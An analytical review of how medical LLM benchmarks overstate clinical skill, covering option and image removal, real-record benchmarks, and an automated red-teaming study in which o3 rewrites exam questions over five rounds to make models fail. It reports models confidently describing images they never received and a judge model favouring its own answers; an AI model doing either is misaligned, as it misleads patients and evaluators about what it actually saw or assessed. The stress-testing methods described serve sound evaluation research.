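Even when a model has never seen a question, the answer options may help it. In the example about the man with pain on urination, lupus and tuberculosis are unlikely after three days of symptoms and one night of unprotected sex, so a model can do well by ruling out bad options. In clinical practice, there is no list of four options that is certain to include the right answer.

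Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from 2,576 exam questions, including all of MedQA's test set. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least 24 percentage points, and the two built for medicine lost the most, 38 and 40 points.

Random guessing accounts for part of this. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses on the others. With four options its score would be

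K + (1 − K)/4

With K at 50.9%, that comes to 63.2%, so guessing would explain about 12 of the 31 points. The other 19 would have to come from ruling out options, recognising an answer the model could not produce unaided, or some change in the question.

Some questions do change when the options are removed, because they make little sense without them. Another MedQA example describes a man with signs of the nerve disease ALS, then asks which option is most likely associated with the cause. The expected answer is a mutation in the SOD1 gene. Without the options, a doctor might reasonably reply that his motor neurons are degenerating, which would not match the key. Nananukul and Kejriwal had an LLM grade the answers, and a veterinarian who reviewed 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49. This is good evidence that the grader could recognise a match with the key, but not that every mismatched answer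 was medically wrong. The 31-point fall therefore probably overstates how much the models depend on the options.

### Facts that somebody else has gathered

Exam writers know the answer to each question and include the facts needed to reach it. The man with pain on urination has already mentioned his trip, and someone has tested his urine. In a clinic, a doctor would have to ask about his sexual history, and the man might not want to discuss it.

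*Green Shielding* (2026) includes a MedQA question that shows how much an answer can depend on the test results supplied. A 66-year-old man has been tired for three months and has a large spleen. The original question also gives his blood counts and describes immature blood cells containing needle-shaped structures, which point strongly to acute myeloid leukaemia. An altered version leaves out the test results, and the remaining facts fit many illnesses, so the useful next step is to order a blood test rather than name a disease.

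*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a 2025 review of benchmarks, cites research in which diagnostic accuracy was 82% on written case histories but 62.7% when the model had to converse with a patient. The Oxford participants' conversations failed in a similar way, since many participants left out facts the model needed.

### The Microsoft stress tests

A team at Microsoft Research looked for such problems by altering benchmark questions and checking how scores changed. They released the work as a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in June 2026. Most of the tests used illustrated quiz questions from two medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM).

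In the first test, removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 87% to 83% on the *JAMA* questions and from 81% to 68% on the *NEJM* questions. The small drop on *JAMA* is unsurprising because doctors who rated the benchmarks had judged that most of its questions could be answered from the text.

The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that do need the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66% with the images and 38% without them. In a separate test on 40 questions, they kept the text but replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

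| | 175 questions, with image | 175 questions, no image | 40 questions, original image | 40 questions, swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 38% | 83% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 37% | 81% | 48% |
| o3 | 62% | 38% | 77% | 53% |
| o4-mini | 59% | 34% | 72% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 3% | 37% | 42% |

GPT-4o scored 3% because it often declined to choose an option when the image was missing. A careful doctor would do the same, but the scoring counted these refusals as wrong answers.

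Two other tests changed the answer options on the 175 questions. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score without images from 38% to 32% and raised its score with images from 66% to 71%. These are differences of ten and eight questions, which could be due to chance. Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. As the researchers replaced one, two, three and then four of them, GPT-5's score without images fell steadily to 20%, the score expected from random guessing, while its score with images rose to 91%.

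The researchers read the fall to 20% as a sign that the models rely on superficial patterns in the options. The fall also counts against contamination as the main explanation, because a model that had memorised the answer should still pick it when only the wrong options change. More likely, GPT-5 did well without images because some of the original wrong options fitted the text badly. The rise to 91% suggests that the new wrong options were easy to reject with the image.

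Finally, the researchers read the models' explanations and found that some correct answers came with faulty reasoning or with descriptions of features that were not in the image. Prompting the models to reason step by step lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini on the NEJM questions and on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images.

### Is it a fault to guess well?

A score of 38% without the image may reflect sensible use of base rates (the frequencies of different diseases in similar patients), so it isn't a failure in itself. Doctors also use the patient's age, symptoms and history. If one of five options is two and a half times as likely as each of the other four, always choosing it will be right 38% of the time (2.5/6.5). However, journal quizzes tend to feature unusual cases, so a model may need to know how often diseases appear in quizzes rather than in clinics.

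Subtracting the 20% for guessing gives a fairer idea of how much GPT-5 could do without the picture:

(38 − 20) / (66 − 20) = 39%

Text alone provided about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing, and the images provided the rest. The 66% score therefore overstates how well the model read the images.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found stronger evidence that benchmarks contain cues unrelated to medicine. They trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without any images. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. General knowledge about chest disease can't plausibly explain that result, so the small model must have learned how the benchmark's writers phrased questions and which answers they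 favoured. Leading models without that training may not use the same cues, but a high score on ReXVQA doesn't prove that a model can read an X-ray.

Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. They suggest that it uses a different process when it assumes an image is there. Alternatively, it may have become more cautious, as GPT-4o did.

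However a model arrives at a guess, the danger in a clinic is that it doesn't disclose that it is guessing. In another of their experiments, leading models confidently described non-existent images more than 60% of the time on average. If a photograph of a mole fails to upload, the patient needs to know that the model has not seen it.

The results with swapped images are harder to interpret. If GPT-5 had ignored the pictures, it would usually have kept its old answer and scored well below 52%, so it must often have followed the new picture. But the text still described the original patient and no longer matched the image. If the history fits shingles and the new picture shows a different rash, a doctor might also give weight to the history and choose shingles. The drop of about 31 points therefore reflects both neglect of the image and reasonable trust in the text. The sample of 40 questions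 is also small. Testing doctors on the same altered questions would show how large a drop to expect from a competent reader.

Questions without a case history avoid most of this conflict. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a test that replaces an X-ray with one that has the opposite label, so the correct answer to a question such as whether fluid is present should change. The study also included models that could not process images. One of these scored 55.3% on the full set of questions. Three models that could process the X-rays scored between 58.2% and 68.8%, so the weakest of them beat the model without images by only about three points.

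### Do newer models still have the problem?

The models in the table were all old by the time the stress tests appeared in *Nature Medicine*. A rerun on newer models used 100 public VQA-RAD questions and gave 79 correct answers with the images and 69 without. Contamination doesn't obviously explain this result, since Xu and colleagues found no sign of it for VQA-RAD in the models they checked. But many VQA-RAD questions have yes-or-no answers, which are easy to guess, so the ten-point gap isn't comparable with GPT-5's 28-point gap on questions chosen because they need the image.

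Asadi and colleagues ran a larger test on four models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. These figures include points available from guessing, so they overstate how much the models could work out from the text. Even so, the problem extended beyond GPT-5 and its predecessors.

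Newer models are also better at using images. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could judge how well two medical images line up, and only the most recent ones did well in most scenarios. When the images were shown as outlines, the best accuracy was only 75%. A model can improve both at reading images and at answering without them, so progress on one doesn't show whether the other has changed. Repeating the 175-question test and the image swap on late-2026 models would take little work and would show directly whether the objection holds.

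### The gap between knowledge and practice tests

The 2025 review *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* covered 39 medical benchmarks for LLMs. It classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as hybrids. Leading models scored 84–90% on exam-style knowledge tests and 45–69% on practice tests. The review concludes that exam scores are a misleading guide to clinical readiness.

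The two ranges use different scales. DiagnosisArena (reported score 46%) counts correct diagnoses. HealthBench (60%) awards points to a model's replies in medical conversations, using criteria written by doctors, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that the model mishandled 40% of its patients. MedAgentBench (70%) counts tasks completed in a simulated record system. The ranges also come from different models tested on different cases. The reviewers did not pool the results because the metrics differed too much.

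Guessing explains little of the gap. Correcting four-option scores for guessing, with (score − 25)/75, lowers 84–90% to 79–87%, still far above 69%. Harder cases and stricter marking could explain much more. If doctors also scored 87% on exam questions and 50% on DiagnosisArena, the gap would come from differences between the tests, not from a weakness specific to LLMs.

Better evidence comes from studies that keep the cases the same and change the format. The fall from 82% to 62.7% in conversation suggests that part of the gap is real, because models lose accuracy when they have to gather the facts. The fall from 82.3% to 50.9% without answer options also supports this, but the marking became stricter too. Neither result measures the gap on real clinical work. Benchmarks such as BRIDGE and MedHELM try to get closer to that work by using material from actual care.

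The review's figures are also out of date. In the 2026 study that EMARKETER describes, GPT scored 88.0% on open-ended medical conversations, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%. OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two specialist tools for doctors, scored 89.6% and 88.4% on the exam questions but 62.6% and 61.3% on the conversations. All five systems would comfortably pass a licensing exam, but their conversation scores differed by up to 27 points.

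## Do tests built from real records and questions give different results?

Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, tested 95 LLMs on text from hospital notes and online consultations. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, had scored 92 out of 100 on US licensing exam questions but scored 44 on BRIDGE. The same model scored 75 on MedHELM, another benchmark that draws on hospital records, according to *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026). So scores do fall when researchers replace exam questions with material from actual care. But the 31-point gap between BRIDGE and MedHELM is larger than the 17-point gap between MedHELM and the exam, which suggests that the size of the fall depends heavily on the choice of tasks and the marking.

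### How researchers turn past care into a test

To build a test from hospital notes, researchers remove identifying details, pick out the relevant text and add an instruction. A model might have to list the drugs in a note, assign billing codes or predict whether the patient died in hospital. The correct answer is usually an existing label, either from specialists who marked up the note or from another part of the record. Wu and colleagues kept the labels that came with their 59 source datasets and did not have clinicians recheck them.

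Questions that doctors type into an AI tool come without a correct answer, so researchers can ask other doctors to rate or compare the tool's replies. Patients' messages to an online doctor come with that doctor's reply, but a different reply might be just as good. Researchers therefore often write a rubric, a list of points that a reply should include or avoid. Marking free text takes experts a lot of time, and in many benchmarks another LLM does it.

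### What a BRIDGE score of 44.8 averages

BRIDGE, published in a journal in June 2026, contains 87 tasks in nine languages, of which 68 use hospital notes or case reports and 19 use online consultations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8% on BRIDGE, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on exams. Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* attributed both scores to the best model. The gap is about the same size when both scores come from one model.

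Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) took 44.8% to mean that the best model had handled fewer than half of the clinical tasks. That is a misreading, because the overall score is an average of different measures:

BRIDGE score = (1/87) × Σ mₖ

where mₖ is the model's score on task k, by whichever measure suits that task. The table gives the best score on each type of task when models received instructions but no worked examples. Different models hold the top scores.

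| Type of task | What the model does | Main measure | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Decides whether one statement follows from another | Accuracy | 87.6 |
| Classification | Picks a category, such as a diagnosis | Accuracy | 70.9 |
| Entity recognition | Finds and labels symptoms, drugs and so on | F1 | 49.4 |
| Similarity | Judges how alike two texts are | Accuracy | 48.5 |
| Summarisation | Shortens a note | Word overlap | 34.7 |
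| Event extraction | Finds items and details such as severity | F1 | 31.8 |
| Question answering | Replies to a health question | Word overlap | 18.4 |
| Coding | Assigns standard medical codes | Accuracy or F1 | 9.9 |

F1 combines sensitivity with PPV. If a note mentions ten drugs and a model lists eight, six of them correctly, its F1 is 2 × 6 / (10 + 8), or 67%.

Word overlap is a poor guide to medical quality. BRIDGE averages three measures of it, based on single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and the longest sequence of words that both answers share in the same order. If the reference answer is "Stop the aspirin before surgery", a model that writes "Discontinue aspirin prior to your operation" gives the same advice but scores only 13%, because it matches one of the five words and none of the four pairs. A model that writes "Continue the aspirin before surgery" gives the opposite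 advice and scores 78%.

A score of 44.8 therefore does not mean that the model makes mistakes with 55% of patients. A competent doctor would also score below 100, but nobody knows how far below, because Wu and colleagues had no human comparison group.

The models lost some marks for reasons that have little to do with medicine. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest in the study, when it was given five solved examples of each task. Five examples can't teach a model much medicine, so most of the gain probably came from learning what format and level of detail the marking required.

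The average also hides differences that would matter to a hospital. On the public leaderboard for Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital's *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash's task scores range from 1.4, for coding, to 97.6. Google's Gemma 4 31B took first place in April 2026 with an average of 46.7, less than two points ahead of Gemini. But on one task that involves predicting deaths, Gemma scored 87.1 and Gemini 32.9.

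The top score of 46.7 is weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Privacy rules limit where researchers can send patient notes, and the ten leading models on that leaderboard included no proprietary model newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Scores by category on MedHELM

MedHELM uses 37 benchmarks to cover 121 health care tasks, which its researchers listed with help from 29 clinicians and sorted into five categories. Twelve of the benchmarks were new and used hospital records, but the collection also includes MedQA and other exam sets. The scores below, out of 100, are for nine models from 2024 and early 2025.

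| Category | Example | Benchmarks | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | Sorting patients' messages | 8 | 76–89 |
| Clinical note generation | Writing up a visit | 6 | 74–85 |
| Clinical decision support | Suggesting possible diagnoses | 12 | 63–77 |
| Medical research assistance | Analysing trial data | 6 | 65–75 |
| Administration and workflow | Assigning billing codes | 5 | 53–63 |

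Models seem to be better at writing notes than at helping with decisions, but the two kinds of task are marked differently. Most decision tasks are marked on whether the model's answer matches a fixed one. For most notes and messages to patients, a jury of three LLMs rated accuracy, completeness and clarity on a five-point scale. The jurors' average ratings for clarity were between 4.7 and 5.0, so fluent writing almost guaranteed high marks for clarity.

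To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 of the same answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43. The jury is about as good a marker as another clinician, but clinicians disagree a lot about what makes a good answer.

Differences in marking also help explain why MedHELM scores are so much higher than BRIDGE scores. Both benchmarks include summaries of clinical notes. The best summarisation score on BRIDGE, measured by word overlap, was 34.7. The best average on MedHELM's note-writing tasks, which the jury mostly marked, was 85. The models and notes also differ, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the difference in marking.

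### Two studies of clinicians' questions with opposite rankings

Two studies from 2026 used questions that clinicians had typed into AI tools while working. One, published in *Nature Medicine*, ranked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 above specialised clinical tools, including OpenEvidence. In the other, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), doctors compared OpenEvidence with three general models, and OpenEvidence did best. The table shows how the studies differ, according to Feng and colleagues.

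| | *Nature Medicine* study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | An organisation's version of ChatGPT | OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 US states |
| Match between grader's specialty and question | None known | Yes |
| Marking | Each answer alone, on a four-point scale with a standard rubric | Two answers side by side, on a five-point scale of preference |
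| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Ranked higher | General models | OpenEvidence |

Feng and colleagues asked the doctors which answer was more accurate, more useful, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete. They measured each tool's lead as

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

For accuracy, this was +25 points for OpenEvidence, about −2 each for Claude and Gemini, and −21 for GPT-5.5. These are preferences rather than error rates. When doctors compared OpenEvidence directly with GPT-5.5, they thought OpenEvidence was more accurate in 45% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 15%. They saw no real difference in the other 40%.

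OpenEvidence, which had a commercial stake in the result, supplied 620 of the questions, emailed the invitations and ran the survey. But the authors have no affiliation with the company and had agreed the plan in advance. Only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the evaluation, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. The tool also led among doctors without accounts, but by a smaller margin.

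In both studies, the kind of tool whose users had supplied the questions did better. Clinicians may take different questions to ChatGPT and to OpenEvidence, and each tool may be better at the questions it usually gets. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also led, by a smaller margin, on 187 HealthBench questions, which did not come from its users.

Every tool also scored better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long. The doctors also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement, they scored 23% to 38% on four of the questions and 9% on which answer was easier to verify. With only 12 graders, a few graders' preferences could have strongly affected the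 *Nature Medicine* ranking.

The order changed again when Feng and colleagues had the three general models, instead of the doctors, judge the same pairs of answers. The models generally agreed with the doctors about the best tool, but GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its ranking of the four tools correlated slightly negatively with the doctors' ranking.

The two studies differ in their questions, graders, marking and model versions, so nobody can tell which difference reversed the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both, so newer general models alone probably don't explain the reversal. Marking both sets of questions by both methods would help identify the cause. Feng and colleagues have released their questions and answers, but the other set was not public when they wrote. Until someone marks both sets both ways, neither ranking is a good reason for a hospital to choose one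 type of tool over the other, unless its staff ask similar questions and value the same things in an answer.

### How few test questions include a medical record

Patients can now download their test results and paste them into a chatbot. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Apple employees, examined whether benchmarks cover this. It used an LLM to classify 18,707 questions from six public benchmarks for health questions from ordinary people. Only 110 (0.6%) included text copied from a medical record, such as a discharge summary. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% and imaging reports in 3.8%.

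The mix of topics also differed from what doctors see in their offices. About 5.5% of the questions were for managing a chronic disease, but chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 questions, only nine of them in the benchmarks closest to how people use chatbots now.

Office visits are a rough standard because people may not want the same things from a chatbot as from a doctor. The percentages also depend on the choice of benchmarks. For example, 3,271 of the questions came from 857 invented cases about sleep and fitness data, each split into several prompts, but even without them only 0.7% of the questions would include text from a medical record. Rajkomar and colleagues left out questions from health professionals, so their figures don't describe BRIDGE or the two studies of clinicians' questions. They also did not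 test any models. They found that a good score on these benchmarks is almost no evidence of how well a model explains a discharge summary.

### Replies to patients at an online hospital

*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on messages and photographs that patients sent to doctors. It uses 5,620 consultations from the online hospital of JD Health, a Chinese company that employs many of the authors. An LLM searched each consultation for a point where the doctor's next reply needed clinical judgement and the patient's images mattered. The researchers cut the consultation off there, and the model under test had to write the reply.

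Another LLM drafted a rubric for each case, using the real doctor's reply as a starting point, and physicians had it revised until they approved. Each criterion j has a weight wⱼ, which is negative for faults such as unsafe advice. With vⱼ = 1 if the reply meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't,

score = Σ wⱼvⱼ / (sum of the positive weights)

and any result below zero counts as zero. Suppose the positive criteria are worth 10, 6 and 4 points and one fault costs 8. A reply that earns the 10 and the 6 but commits the fault scores (16 − 8)/20, or 40%.

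The doctors' original replies scored higher than those of all 19 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more of the positive criteria than the doctors but lost more points for faults. The doctors' advantage was clearest when the next step was to take a history. They scored about 70 on those cases, while every model scored below 50, often because the models answered when they should have asked for missing information.

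The doctors' overall lead over the best model was small, and on a sample of 200 cases their replies scored slightly lower than those of Claude Opus 4.7 (50.3 versus 50.7). The doctors had been working on a service that expects a reply within roughly 20 seconds. Other doctors, with plenty of time and access to reference material, scored 60.1 on the same cases.

The rubrics may favour the original doctors, because they were developed from those doctors' replies and some criteria enforce the platform's length limit. Physicians removed criteria that were too specific to one reply. The doctors who had more time did not have that advantage and still beat the models, so the human lead probably does not come only from the rubrics. The absolute scores are less certain. A panel of physicians gave Claude's replies to another 200 cases an average of 59.5, while three LLM markers gave between 49.3 and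 52.7.

### What past records leave out

All of these tests use real material, but it is fixed and contains only what somebody chose to ask, order and write down. The 58-year-old woman, for example, told her GP that she was tired and mentioned a cough as she got up to leave. The GP might have asked about her sleep and mood, ordered no tests and recorded "tiredness". A test built from that record could give a model details of her sleep, but it would have no answer to a question about weight loss and no image to provide if the model's output included a chest X-ray request. If the label were the GP's diagnosis, an answer of lung cancer would count as wrong, even if she turned out to have it a year later.

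MedRealMM partly avoids this problem because its rubrics can reward a good question. But the test ends with the model's reply, and the patient's next message in the archive answers the doctor's questions rather than the model's. MedRealMM can therefore show that a model asks too few questions, but not whether it would use the answers well.

A record can also make the task too easy. An LLM that reads the notes can pick up a doctor's suspicions from the tests ordered, as Epic's first sepsis model did. In a record, as in an exam question, somebody has also already gathered the useful facts.

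Treatment is even harder to judge from past records. If a model recommends a different drug from the one the patient took, the record shows only what happened on the drug taken. A grader can compare the recommendation with guidelines or a specialist's opinion, but not with how the patient would have done on the recommended drug.

Researchers also discard the messiest cases. Feng and colleagues left out questions that came in the middle of a conversation and had an LLM lightly rewrite the rest to remove identifying details. Zhou and colleagues removed consultations that were very short or broke off early. An online service has to deal with patients who stop replying halfway through, perhaps because they are confused or too ill to type, but this test leaves them out.

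## What do benchmarks with new or altered questions reveal?

Researchers can guard against contamination by writing questions from recent cases, or by altering old questions so that a remembered answer no longer helps. The results vary widely. GPT-5 lost about six points on one set of rewritten cases, while in another study the typical model eventually failed on 94% of the questions it had first answered correctly. Most of that difference comes from what the researchers changed and how many attempts they made.

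### New questions twice a year

*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from case reports, in which doctors describe a single patient, often because the case was unusual. The first edition uses reports from the first half of 2025, sampled across 72 disease groups. OpenAI's o3 model turned each report into an opening scenario and three to six multiple-choice questions with ten options each. In one case, a 30-year-old woman has had knee pain for two years. The model being tested has to interpret her X-ray, choose the next investigation, read a biopsy image and pick a chemotherapy regimen, receiving more information about her at each step.

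A second copy of o3 repeatedly reviewed the questions for the first to correct, and a third removed any that still had errors. A team of 239 doctors then checked the remaining questions against the original reports. The finished benchmark has 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions.

The best of the 26 models tested was o3, with a score of 35.7%, just ahead of GPT-5 with 35.5%. These scores look low partly because a case counts as correct only if the model gets every question in it right. Cases have 4.7 questions on average, so if mistakes were independent, the share of questions answered correctly, q, would satisfy

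q^4.7 = 0.357

which gives q = 80%. If mistakes tend to fall in the same cases, q is somewhat lower.

Wang and colleagues also gave 100 of the cases to 78 doctors and marked their answers in the same way. Senior doctors scored highest. Less senior doctors scored slightly lower, marginally behind o3 and GPT-5. So the low score mostly reflects how hard the questions are. The questions are also unlike a GP's usual work, since doctors classed 84% of the cases as rare conditions, though most models' scores on rare and common conditions were within about five points of each other. Another weakness is that o3 wrote, criticised and screened the questions it was then tested on. This could explain why it came first, since it led the best models from other companies by only one or two points.

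### Did older cases give inflated scores?

In a pilot study, Wang and colleagues used the same software to write questions from reports published in five half-year periods, from early 2023 to early 2025, and tested models on 200 cases from each period. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on cases from before its knowledge cutoff (the date its training data end) and almost ten points lower on later cases. They report the same pattern for the other models.

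GPT-5 could not have memorised the questions, because they were new. Its training data may have included the case reports behind them, which would be a form of contamination. But the later cases may also have involved drugs or discoveries too recent to be in that data, and this gap would be a problem for a doctor relying on the model. A difference between two periods could even be due to chance, because with 200 cases per period its margin of error is about ten points. No doctor had checked the questions.

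Because the models have different cutoff dates, harder cases would be an unlikely explanation if each model's score fell at its own cutoff. A harder batch would lower every model's score at the same time. To separate contamination from missing knowledge, researchers could look at new cases that require only long-established medical knowledge. A drop in scores on those cases would suggest that the models had been relying on memorized older reports.

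### Old cases with rival diagnoses and misleading details

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, present DyReMe, which rewrites existing cases. Its main version is in Chinese and draws on three public datasets of symptoms and diagnoses. GPT-4.1 does the rewriting, in four steps:

1. It looks up a rival diagnosis with similar symptoms. For phaeochromocytoma, a tumour that can cause high blood pressure and headaches, the rival might be an adrenal adenoma, another tumour of the same gland.
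2. It picks one of four traps at random and uses the rival to build it. The patient may offer a wrong self-diagnosis, mention a distracting medical history, repeat misleading information from elsewhere or put too much weight on a minor symptom.
3. It rewrites the message in the style of an invented patient. It borrows only the person's medical knowledge, clarity and manner, because a detail such as working in a mine could give away a lung disease.
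4. It checks whether the result is hard, logical and true to the symptoms, and revises it until it passes.

The table compares scores on the original cases with scores on three rewritten versions. Self-Evolving and DyVal2 are general methods that mostly rephrase a question or add noise. Each score averages how often the right diagnosis was the model's first suggestion, among its first three, and among its first five.

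| | Original cases | Self-Evolving | DyVal2 | DyReMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.8 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 69.5 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 73.0 | 69.7 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.8 | 70.3 | 66.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 | 67.1 | 65.3 | 57.9 |

All 11 models did worse on DyReMe, by 5.4 to 10.0 points. The traps are a better explanation than contamination for most of the fall, since the questions became much easier when Zhang and colleagues left out the traps and rival diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues present the fall as evidence that static benchmarks overestimate what models can do, partly because of contamination. But if the models had been recalling the wording of the original cases, Self-Evolving should have lowered their scores too, and ten of the 11 scored slightly higher on it.

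A misleading detail can also change which answer is best. In the paper's example, the rewritten patient reports high blood pressure, headaches and a suspected lump on the kidney, and a careful doctor could not choose between the two tumours from those findings alone. If the original diagnosis were no longer the best answer in 5% of the rewritten cases, even a perfect model could lose up to five percentage points. Three experts rated the rewritten questions 3.9 out of 5 for sense and clinical relevance, against 4.0 for the originals. These ratings are encouraging, but the sample was small, and a relevant question can still have the wrong answer marked as correct.

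DyReMe also adds a false health claim to each message to test whether the model corrects it. The models failed to correct 20–40% of these claims. These failures may matter more to patients than the lower scores, since someone could get the right diagnosis and still believe something harmful.

### The red-teaming study and its 94%

In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) automated the red-teaming of medical LLMs, which means deliberately trying to make them fail. The study, which *Nature Health* published in July 2026, covers 15 models, plus o3-mini in the tests described here. The models' median score was 86% on the original MedQA questions and still 80% after the researchers told them that more than one option could be correct.

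Pan and colleagues then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and had a copy of o3 alter them to try to cause a wrong answer. o3 had up to five rounds per question. In each round it chose one or more of six kinds of alteration, and it could see which ones had already not worked. o3 stopped at the model's first wrong answer, and the model counted as having failed the question whether that answer came in the first round or the fifth.

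The table lists the six alterations. The last column gives Pan and colleagues' own view of how likely something similar is in health care.

| Alteration | What changes | Is the original answer still right? | Judged valid | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | "None of the options are correct" replaces the right option | No | About 100% | Low |
| Question inversion | The question asks which options are not correct | No | 96% | Low |
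| Choice expansion | There are eight or nine options | Yes | 86% | Low |
| Narrative distraction | The case includes an irrelevant remark | Yes | About 100% | Medium |
| Cognitive bait | Three sentences favour a wrong answer | Yes | Not given | High |
| Physiological impossibility | One number becomes impossible, and a new option says so | No | 97% | High |

In half of the alterations, then, the right answer changes on purpose, and a model that keeps its original answer fails. One question describes a two-year-old boy with anaemia after a bout of bloody diarrhoea. The original answer was haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a serious complication of some gut infections. The altered version raises his platelet count a hundredfold, to an impossible 4,500,000, and adds an instruction to choose only the option about false information if the model spots any. A model that still answers haemolytic uraemic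 syndrome has missed a typing error and failed to follow the instruction, but it has made the right diagnosis.

Question inversion had the largest effect of the six alterations. The model has to select every option that doesn't fit, and a partial list counts as wrong. DeepSeek-R1 failed one of these questions by naming three of the four unlikely causes of a man's flank pain. Pan and colleagues argue that such failures reveal reliance on something like memorisation, because a model that understood the medicine could answer either version. But the model could also have slipped in following an awkward instruction. The doctors in the study checked the altered questions but did not answer them, so there is no human error rate for comparison. Cognitive bait is much closer than inversion to what a patient or colleague might say, and Pan and colleagues describe it as ineffective on MedQA.

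Flawed alterations add up as well. For a question about the most appropriate treatment, deleting the best option can leave a second-best one that many doctors would defend. Suppose that 5% of alterations are flawed in a way that makes a good answer count as wrong. Over five rounds, a model that never made a mistake would fail

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

of the questions.

The median model's failure rate was also 94%. The average across the 16 models was about 91%, and the lowest was 69%, for o4-mini. Three separate runs with o3 each gave a failure rate close to 77%, so the results are reproducible. They show that an automated attacker can nearly always find some version of an exam question that a 2024 or 2025 model gets wrong.

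### The worst case and the usual error rate

If each alteration has a chance q of producing a wrong answer, and the alterations are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in k tries is

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With q at 20%, one try flips 20% of answers, five tries flip 67% and ten tries flip 89%. The model is the same in all three cases and answers four out of five altered questions correctly. A failure rate of 94% over five tries corresponds to a q of only 43%, and o4-mini's 69% corresponds to about 21%. These estimates are rough because the attacker learned from its failures and combined alterations in later rounds.

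A hospital that wants to know how many errors to expect needs a different number. It should weight each alteration by how often it occurs:

expected extra errors = Σ wⱼeⱼ

where wⱼ is the share of real cases that contain alteration j and eⱼ is the share of answers it flips. Suppose 30% of patients mention something irrelevant, which flips 5% of answers, and another 10% offer a wrong self-diagnosis, which flips 20%. The expected loss is 0.30 × 5% + 0.10 × 20%, or 3.5%. An attacker who could try both alterations on every patient would flip 24%.

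DyReMe comes closer to measuring average performance because it scores every rewritten case rather than searching for one the model fails, but it puts a trap in every case. If only one in five real patients presented such a trap, and the rest resembled the original cases, GPT-5's loss of 6.1 points would shrink to about 1.2. Conversation records from a health service could show how many patients do so.

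Searching for the worst case is still useful, because developers want to find faults before patients do, and because someone trying to extract private records from a hospital's chatbot can try as often as they like. But it is a mistake to read the result as an ordinary error rate. *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), published by the authors' institute, MCML, makes a similar mistake when it calls high exam scores "an illusion" and describes the models as easily confused by the slightest detour in a conversation.

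A second test in the same study supports that view better. Pan and colleagues altered 192 open-ended health questions from HealthBench, using only the irrelevant remarks, the misleading hints and the impossible numbers. Doctors judged 92% to 97% of the altered prompts valid. The six best models failed in 76% of cases on average. This is worrying because the alterations were fairly realistic and the attacker got only one attempt at each case.

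The result is still not an average over ordinary patients, because the attacker first found something the model had done right, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and then wrote a message designed to make it stop. Some answers would probably have changed after any rewording, and a control group of harmless rewordings would show how many.

The models in the study date from 2024 to mid-2025. The reasoning models o4-mini, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 resisted the MedQA attacks best, so today's stronger models may well do better.

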